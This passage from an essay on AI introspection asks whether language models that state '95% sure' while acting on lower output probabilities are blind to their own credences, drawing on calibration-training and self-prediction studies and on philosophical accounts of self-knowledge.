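After seeing the first result, the researcher made an unplanned change and trained on all 2,000 questions. This raised the AUROC to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for the spread of the original model's output probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. Gemma still reported almost only 95% or 5% confidence. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time when it reported 95% and 22.3% of the time when it reported 5%. Its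 overall accuracy was 49.7%, again lower than before training, so the training had changed its answers as well as its reports. The improvement also needs replication because the change was unplanned.

Despite its name, this method bases its training targets on whether Gemma's sampled answers are correct, rather than on their self-consistency. If Gemma gives the same wrong answer ten times, its samples agree completely, but its target is 5%. The researcher needed an answer key to set the targets, and Gemma gave no correct answers to 729 of the 2,000 questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a small model can learn to predict its mistakes than about whether it can report its own confidence.

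### What an outsider could learn

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions about capital cities right, but only 45 of 100 about minor footballers. It learns to say "95%" about capitals and "45%" about footballers. Its reports have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of about 0.80. Anyone who had seen its past results could have made the same reports from the topic of each question alone.

These reports may also be unfaithful. A model might have an internal confidence of 0.8 in half of its answers about footballers and 0.1 in the other half. If it reports the average, 45%, for every answer, the report does not match its internal confidence in any of them. Training that rewards correctness cannot show that a model has first-person access to its internal confidence, because the training never compares the reports with that confidence.

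Rewarding a match with internal confidence is better in this respect, but an outsider could also learn to predict that confidence from a list of questions and the model's agreement rates. Good results on a different subject make it less likely that the model learned this way, because hard trivia questions and hard mathematics problems show different signs of difficulty, though some signs, such as rare words or complicated phrasing, may carry over. A better control is to give a second model the same information and see whether it can predict the first model's confidence equally well. Kadavath and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind and found that each model had a modest advantage on its own answers.

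### Comparing self-prediction with prediction by another model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, developed this comparison for simple behaviours, such as what the second letter of a model's answer to a given prompt would be, or whether the answer would be an even number. They trained one model on its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on new tasks. If the first model had learned only from the examples, it should have had no consistent advantage over the second.

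Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so capability alone does not explain the advantage. More training data did not close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without any new examples of self-prediction. It then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%.

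One of their results directly concerns output probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average error in these frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it to predict another model reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so the model's predictions reflected facts about its probabilities that were not in the examples.

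This is good evidence that information about a model's own probabilities can influence its reports about itself. However, a model that answers "a" 70% of the time has not stated that the probability is 70%. The models' ability to predict their own behavior was also limited. Before training, they did little better than guessing the most common response. After training, they still could not predict features of long responses, and Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's challenge.

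Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that *Looking Inward* did not control for how similar the models were. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, that had not been trained in self-prediction. Some of these models differed only in the random values they started training with. If a model's answers predict the probabilities of such a similar model as well as they predict its own, the success could come from what the two models have in common.

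In their first experiment, the researchers used pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They measured each model's preference directly, as the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities, and also by asking it which sentence was better. In a second experiment, they did the same with two possible next words. They then correlated each model's prompted judgements with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

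The models mostly gave sensible judgements, so they understood the questions. But in the grammar experiment, even the correlation between a model's judgements and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. One model's judgements correlated more strongly with another's probabilities when the two models were more similar, but a model predicted its own probabilities no better than this similarity would explain. Song and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of privileged access.

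The missing advantage is weaker evidence than it seems that models' judgements do not follow their own probabilities, because it would also be missing if the judgements reproduced those probabilities exactly. A model's judgements would then correlate with another model's probabilities exactly as strongly as the two models' probabilities correlate with each other, so similarity would account for even the model's perfect match with itself. The low correlations are better evidence that the judgements do not follow the probabilities. Allowing for similarity, models also matched their own probabilities slightly less well than those of unrelated models, which suggests that the judgements depend more on what models have in common than on what is particular to each. The experiments concerned grammar and word choice, so they do not show whether the same is true of confidence in factual answers.

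### Whether behaviour is enough

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that even a clear advantage in self-prediction would not establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require a report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone (*privileged access*), and to come from a *second-order* process, in which one state of the model represents something about another.

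Singh and colleagues first show how easily a test can fail the condition of privileged access. In earlier work, models had learned from examples in a prompt to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict such labels equally well from the words of the input, before the network had processed them. In one case, the labels described whether a model favoured its own knowledge or a contradictory claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B had predicted one set of these labels with 46% accuracy, while a classifier given only the names of two things mentioned in the question reached 50%. Any test of confidence reports should therefore include a classifier trained on the questions alone.

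Self-prediction in *Looking Inward* does better on privileged access, but Singh and colleagues doubt that it is second-order. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked for the second letter of its answer might work out the answer and then read off the letter. It would be thinking about the answer and would not need to represent any of its own states. The same process would explain why its predictions had the right frequencies. To state a confidence of 70%, however, the model would also have to turn the strength of its tendency to give an answer into a number.

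The demand for a second-order process is stricter than the question of self-blindness requires. Singh and colleagues apply it to theories that treat introspection as inspecting inner states, and they accept that other accounts require less. The transparency method, for example, lets a person learn what she believes by thinking about the world. If a model could learn how confident it is by working through the question again, and no other model could learn this by doing the same, it would have better access to its own confidence than an outsider has, even without an inner monitor.

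They also warn, more importantly for training experiments, that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task without showing anything about what it could do before. A model might pass every comparison with an outsider after training even if it couldn't report its confidence beforehand.

### Restored access or a new skill

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need training that teaches a model how to use confidence numbers but gives it no information about its own confidence. For example, they could train it on urns with known contents, so that it learns to say "70%" when 70 of 100 balls are red. They could then ask it factual questions on which its internal confidence differs from that of a closely related model, and check which of the two its reports match more closely.

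Restored access would be more plausible if, after only these lessons, the model's reports followed its own confidence more closely than they followed the other model's. Neither model's confidence appeared in the training, so the lessons could not have taught the model which questions it was sure of. The case would be stronger if researchers then changed the model's confidence in some answers, without further lessons in reporting, and its reports changed to match. A classifier that saw only the questions would not predict that change.

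An even smaller intervention would add a set amount to the model's score for each confidence number, the same for every question. This could remove a constant push towards "95%", but could not add information about any particular question. If the reports then followed the model's own confidence, information about that confidence must already have been reaching them.

If the reports follow the model's confidence only after it has trained on many examples of that confidence, the model more likely learned a new skill. If they never follow it more closely than a similar model's, the model has probably learned only what an outsider could. Failure after the urn lessons alone would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned arithmetic about urns without learning to apply percentages to its own answers.

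The existing training experiments do not make this comparison. ConfTuner, Guo and colleagues' reward and the Gemma experiment all use known right answers, while Liu and colleagues also train on the model's own internal confidence. These experiments show that models can learn to give much better reports, but not whether training restores access to the model's own probabilities or teaches a new skill.

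## Whether the divergence is a case of self-blindness

Since training can create abilities as well as uncover them, the case for self-blindness has to rest on models that nobody has trained to report their confidence well. Suppose the model from the first example, which gives every answer an output probability of 0.7 but always says "95% sure", is one of these. The argument that it is self-blind has five premises:

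1. The model has credences.
2. Its output probabilities show what they are, so its credence in each answer is about 0.7.
3. When it says "95% sure", it expresses a belief about its own credence.
4. That belief is false because the model has no first-person access to the credence.
5. The model is otherwise rational and has the concept of a degree of belief.

If all of this is true, the model knows what it believes but is blind to how strongly it believes it. But the premises must all be true of the same model, and the evidence for them comes from different models. The models that state nearly the same confidence every time are mostly small, while the best evidence that confidence guides choices comes from larger ones.

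### Credences and output probabilities

Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that models have credences. They also distinguish the mentalist view that a credence is a real state that helps to cause behaviour from the behaviourist view, held by many economists, that it is a number a theorist works out from an agent's choices. The argument for self-blindness depends on the mentalist view. If a credence were only a summary of choices, the model would have no inner state to be blind to, and saying "95%" while betting at 0.7 would only be inconsistent behaviour.

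The argument does not require the model to be conscious. As Keeling and Street note, someone can think that credences are functional states, which a computer could have, without thinking the same about experience. A harder objection to answer is that models may have states that do only part of what a credence does. The best reply is that confidence helped to guide the models' choices in the abstention experiments. It is reasonable to conclude that something in these models does much of what a credence does, although researchers have not yet shown that it stays the same when a question is reworded.

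The claim that output probabilities measure this state is much weaker, because the probability of an answer depends heavily on the text before it. Converting each probability to the accuracy observed at that level doesn't give a single figure either, since Kim and Kang found that a conversion fitted in one context did not carry over to another.

However, the argument does not need an exact figure. Suppose the model gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets none for withholding its answer. It should then answer only if its credence in the answer is above 0.5. If it withholds an answer but states 95% confidence in it, its report does not match its credence, whatever its output probability is. This assumes that the model values the points as instructed, which is doubtful given how GPT-4o behaved when researchers told it what threshold to use. An experimenter could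 reduce the doubt by raising the penalty in steps and checking that the model withholds answers in a consistent order. If it does, but still states 95% confidence in all of them, its reports do not reflect the differences in its credences.

### What the report expresses, and whether access is missing

"It will probably rain" can express a credence without being about it, while "I'm 95% sure" looks more like a statement about the speaker. But a model could learn to write sentences like the second from human text whether or not it had any view of its own confidence, so the form of such a sentence is poor evidence of what produced it.

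One reply is that children also learn these words from other people, and that what matters is how the model uses the number. Suppose the model can pass a question to a second model that is equally well informed and 80% sure of its answer. If the first model believes that its confidence is 95%, it should keep the question. If it regularly outputs "95%" and then passes the question on, the number probably does not express a belief about the model's confidence.

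Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicts which answers it will stand by, which suggests that the number has some use beyond conversation. This creates a difficulty for the argument, because if the number comes from the state that guides decisions, that state may be the credence and the report may be faithful. For the argument to work, a model must believe its confidence is 95% but act on a lower credence, like the bettor with the ferry ticket. The abstention experiments do not show that any model does this.

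Even a false belief about one's credence does not show that one lacks access to it. According to Parrott, a person with such access is disposed to form true beliefs about her own attitudes, but other things can mask a disposition. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, although it doesn't break when someone drops it. Similarly, a habit of giving high numbers could mask a model's access to its credence. To show that the model lacks access, researchers would have to remove the habit and find that its reports still did not follow its credence.

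The self-prediction experiments don't settle whether the divergence is a case of self-blindness. Models predicted their own behavior better than outsiders did only after training, which may have revealed an ability they already had or created a new one.

The remaining premise is that the model is otherwise rational and has the relevant concepts. Models can be inconsistent when a question is reworded, but so can people, and Parrott notes that a rational person can have an irrational belief. On his account, a belief is rational only if the person is disposed to judge, in the right circumstances, that there is adequate reason for it. If we extend this to credences, a model that acts on a credence of 0.7 should be disposed to judge, on reflection, that the answer is about 70% likely. A model that always judges the answer 95% likely would fail this standard for every answer, which is a more serious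 fault than an occasional irrational belief.

### A known credence, badly reported

Anyone who rejects the argument still has to explain why the model states 95% confidence. The model may know its credence but report it inaccurately, because of random error or a bad scale.

Psychologists have considered random error as an explanation of human overconfidence. Subjective probabilities had generally seemed too cautious in studies of how people revise their opinions, but too confident in studies of calibration. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and showed that the same data can produce both results, depending on how they are analysed. They then reproduced the effect with a model in which people start from true judgements and random error disturbs their estimates.

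Suppose, for example, that a speaker has a credence of 0.5 in 100 answers, 0.7 in another 100 and 0.9 in a third 100, and that these credences are perfectly calibrated. Random error sometimes moves the speaker's report of a credence to a neighbouring level. The table shows how many answers receive each report.

| Credence | Says 50% | Says 70% | Says 90% | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 54% |
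| 0.7 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 86% |
| **Share right** | 54% | 70% | 86% | |

The speaker's credences are neither underconfident nor overconfident, but the reports can look like either. The speaker seems underconfident because a credence of 0.9 is reported as only 86% on average. Yet only 86% of the answers are right when the speaker says "90%", which looks like overconfidence.

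Random error of this kind cannot explain the model that always reports "95%". In the table, the errors cancel out, so the average report is 70%, the same as the accuracy. But the model's average report is 25 points above its accuracy. Harvey (1997) raises a related objection to explaining human overconfidence by random error, arguing that supporters of this explanation seem to use the word "overconfidence" for a phenomenon quite different from the one cognitive psychologists set out to explain.

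Random error would also leave the average of many reports about the same answer close to the credence. If the average stays near 95% however often we ask the model, something else is raising it. In Gemma 3, two sets of ratings made under different prompts agreed much better than they would if the ratings were mostly noise.

The model might know its credences but consistently convert them to numbers that are too high, which would raise its average stated confidence. It should then still know which answers it is surer of, even if it gives them all the same number. One test is to show the model two of its answers and ask which it is more confident in. If it knows its credences, it should usually choose the answer that it would withhold only at a higher penalty, whereas if it is self-blind, it should do no better than a similar model shown the same questions and answers.

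### Other explanations of the number

The model may simply have learned to sound assertive. If raters prefer replies that sound sure, preference tuning will make such replies more likely. "95% sure" would then work like a firm tone of voice and would not express a belief the model has about itself.

If this explanation is right, the number should depend on the style of the conversation and hardly at all on the answer. The form of the question does have a large effect on stated confidence. But when Kim and Kang gave models answers that belonged to different questions, the average stated confidence was only 0.183. The models therefore lower the number when an answer is absurd, although they barely lower it for a plausible wrong answer. A habit of sounding sure can explain why the numbers are generally high, but the models must also be evaluating the answer to some extent. One could measure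 the contribution of the habit by training a model to write more hesitantly. If the numbers reflect only style, they should fall while the model continues to withhold the same answers.

Another possibility is that the model has two conflicting estimates. The process that produces the answer might give it a probability of 0.7, while a separate process that evaluates the answer gives it 0.95. The model's stated confidence would then match one of its estimates, so the model would be incoherent rather than self-blind. Shoemaker takes a similar view of people who appear to have false beliefs about their own beliefs.

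If a model has two estimates, both should guide its choices, whereas a self-blind model should act only on the credence that it cannot report. The abstention experiments give some support for two estimates, because output probability and stated confidence each helped to predict which answers the models withheld. A further test would be to ask for the confidence figure before some choices and not others. If the figure comes from an estimate that can guide behaviour, stating it first might make the model's choices fit it more closely. But a model with two estimates could still be self-blind, since it might have access to only one of them.

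The wording of the usual prompt may also explain the divergence. Kim and Kang, following Tian and colleagues, asked each model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", which is a question about the answer. A model that answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives a probability of 0.95 is wrong about geography, and perhaps about how often such answers are right, but it has not reported its own credence.

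If stated confidence is a judgement about the answer, it should be much the same whoever gave the answer. Kim and Kang's results mostly fit this. Models rated their confidence in their own wrong answers only 4.4 percentage points higher than in another model's wrong answers to the same questions. The prompt did not identify who wrote each answer, and Kim and Kang suggest that the small preference may reflect agreement with what the model already believes.

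Changing the prompt to "How confident are you in this answer?" may not help the argument for self-blindness much, because a thinker who uses the transparency method answers that question by considering how likely the answer is to be right. A model that judges an answer 95% likely to be right should therefore also report 95% confidence. If its output probability of 0.7 is a credence in the same answer, the model has two conflicting estimates, but if it isn't a credence, the model is just overconfident.

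A weak judgement about the answer and a habit of giving high numbers can together explain most of what experiments have found about stated confidence, and neither requires self-blindness.

### The constitutive theorist's replies

Suppose an experiment ruled out all of these explanations and found a model that acts on a credence of 0.7, believes that its credence is 0.95, and never corrects this belief by reflection. Parrott distinguishes two claims that constitutive theorists make, sometimes together, and such a model would appear to be a counterexample to both. The first is that having an attitude partly consists in believing that one has it, but the model has a credence of 0.7 without believing that it does. The second is that believing one has an attitude partly consists in having it, but the model believes that it has a credence of 0.95 when it doesn't.

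A constitutive theorist can reply that the view applies only to rational thinkers with the relevant concepts, and that the model is not rational enough. A thinker who can never make her reports match the credences she acts on is arguably not rational in the required sense.

Alternatively, the theorist can deny that the state is a credence. Many internal states guide what a system does without being attitudes. The processes that make a person sweat respond to her temperature and help control it, but they are not beliefs about her temperature. A state that guides a model's choices but never influences its sincere self-reports might be more like these processes than like a degree of belief.

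Critics may object that these replies make the constitutive view unfalsifiable. Whenever someone finds a thinker who lacks self-knowledge, a defender of the view can say that the thinker is irrational or that the unknown state isn't a credence. This would be like defending the claim that all good cooks taste their food by denying that anyone who doesn't is a good cook.

The theorist can answer that the view is a claim about what belief is, not a prediction that experiments might refute. But this answer is satisfactory only if the theorist can say what makes a thinker rational, and what makes a state a credence, without mentioning self-knowledge. Tests of rationality could include whether the thinker revises its beliefs when it gets new evidence and avoids sets of bets that are certain to lose. For credence, the tests of choice, evidence and rewording already proposed would be enough. A model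 that passed all these tests and still couldn't report its credence would count against the constitutive view, and a theorist who dismissed it would be defining rationality or credence to suit the theory.

The reply about rationality is fairly strong at present, because models fail some tests that have nothing to do with self-knowledge, such as answering consistently when a question is reworded. The reply may become weaker as models improve on these tests.

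The reply about credence is less convincing when the blindness is only partial. Parrott's resident still glances over his shoulder in a neighbourhood he now judges safe, and he still seems to believe it is unsafe. If a belief can be this isolated from a person's judgements, isolation alone cannot show that a model's state is not a credence. The theorist might say that the resident's belief counts because he has normal access to most of his other beliefs. But a model that is blind only to its degrees of belief also has a good deal of access to its beliefs, since it can report which answers it accepts.

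### When a self-report is introspective

Whether a model is self-blind also depends on what counts as introspection in a model. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Their definition does not require the process to be immediate or private, or the model to be conscious.

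Comșa and Shanahan illustrate this with two requests to Google's Gemini models. In one, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. They conclude that the description was most likely an imitation of how human writers describe their work, so they do not count it as introspection.

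The other request concerned the model's sampling temperature. Gemini 1.0 Pro has no direct access to this setting, and when Comșa and Shanahan asked it to estimate the value, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote a strange sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "high". The temperature affected the sentence, which affected the judgement, so the model's self-report met the causal condition. The model was sometimes wrong, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often.

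Their condition helps to separate some of the explanations for why a model outputs "95% sure". If the model outputs "95%" whatever its credence is, no causal process links the credence to the number. If it has a bad scale, the credence does influence the number, but the report is still not introspective because it is inaccurate.

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that this account of introspection is too permissive. In the temperature example, the model draws a conclusion from text that anyone could read. Zakharova compares the model to a person who reads her own paragraph about elephants, finds it confused and concludes that she must have been anxious when she wrote it. She could conclude the same about anyone else who had written that paragraph.

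According to Zakharova, genuine introspection has what philosophers call *immunity to error through misidentification*. Someone who feels hungry in the usual way may be wrong that the feeling is hunger, but she cannot wonder whether she is the one feeling it. Gemini's judgement about its temperature lacks this immunity because the sentence it assesses could have come from another model.

This objection seems right about the temperature example, where the model closely resembles a self-blind creature that has to learn about itself from evidence available to others. But it does not apply to every report. When researchers swapped Gemma 3's activations between questions, its confidence rating changed even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. So the rating depended on something that another reader of the text would not have, unless that reader was a copy of the same model.

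Zakharova also argues that language models lack a persistent subject who could introspect. Each step of a conversation is a separate event, perhaps on different machines, and the steps are linked mainly by the text of the conversation. Zakharova thinks this text cannot replace the connected memories, beliefs and desires that make a person the same subject over time. Comșa and Shanahan partly anticipated this worry by having the model write the sentence and judge it in a single reply. Models often give an answer and a confidence figure in a single reply too, so the confidence report may not require much persistence. If Zakharova is right, however, there is no subject to be self-blind, and the argument for self-blindness fails as well.

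A third objection is that the account counts ordinary self-monitoring as introspection. Zakharova directs it mainly at a similar definition by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, on which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. Zakharova notes that a network of thermostats also tracks its own states and uses them to control what it does. Kammerer and Frankish could reply that a thermostat has no mental states. But Zakharova argues that if the network's states closely matched a person's mental states, then by this definition that person could "introspect" by checking the readouts.

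Kammerer and Frankish exclude from introspection the case of a scientist who learns about her own mind by applying a theory to her behaviour or to brain images. But Zakharova objects that they never explain what distinguishes introspection from other self-monitoring. This matters for confidence because a model's confidence might control whether it answers, as a thermostat controls a boiler, without the model being able to report it. Evidence that confidence guides abstention is therefore not evidence of introspection, and is compatible with self-blindness.

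### A model shown its own probabilities

Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could assess its uncertainty by generating several answers to a question and measuring how similar they are. If it did this without showing the answers to the user and reported the result accurately, they would count the report as introspective. On Shoemaker's definition, the same model could be self-blind. If it generates 20 answers, finds that 14 agree and reports a confidence of 70%, it has learned its confidence by observing its own behaviour, as anyone else who could run the model could do. By contrast, a thinker who considers the question again can express her credence without inferring it from a record of her past answers.

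Suppose an experimenter shows the 100-question model a log of its answers with the output probability of each, explains what the figures mean and asks again how sure it was. Suppose also that the output probabilities are its credences. The log shows 0.7 beside every answer, and the model reports that it was about 70% sure. This report is faithful, but a stranger could have given the same figure by reading the log.

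The correction does not show that the model was self-blind, because it might have been able to reach 70% without the log. Before showing the model the log, the experimenter should therefore ask it to reconsider its answers and compare them with draws from an urn, as in the bettor's case. If its stated confidence stays at 95% until it is given the log, the case for self-blindness is much stronger.

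The experimenter could also show the model a false log, with 0.4 beside the same answers. If the model has first-person access to its credence, it should be more willing to accept the true log than the false one. Accepting either log is not enough evidence by itself, since models may agree with whatever a user tells them. The false log might also lower the model's credence, so the experimenter has to check the model's choices as well.

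Suppose the model accepts both logs equally readily. It reports 70% after reading the true log and 40% after reading the false one, but in both cases it keeps choosing as if its credence were 0.7. This pattern would look like self-blindness about a degree of belief, because the model's reports depend on which log it has read, while its choices depend on a credence that it can learn only from an accurate log.
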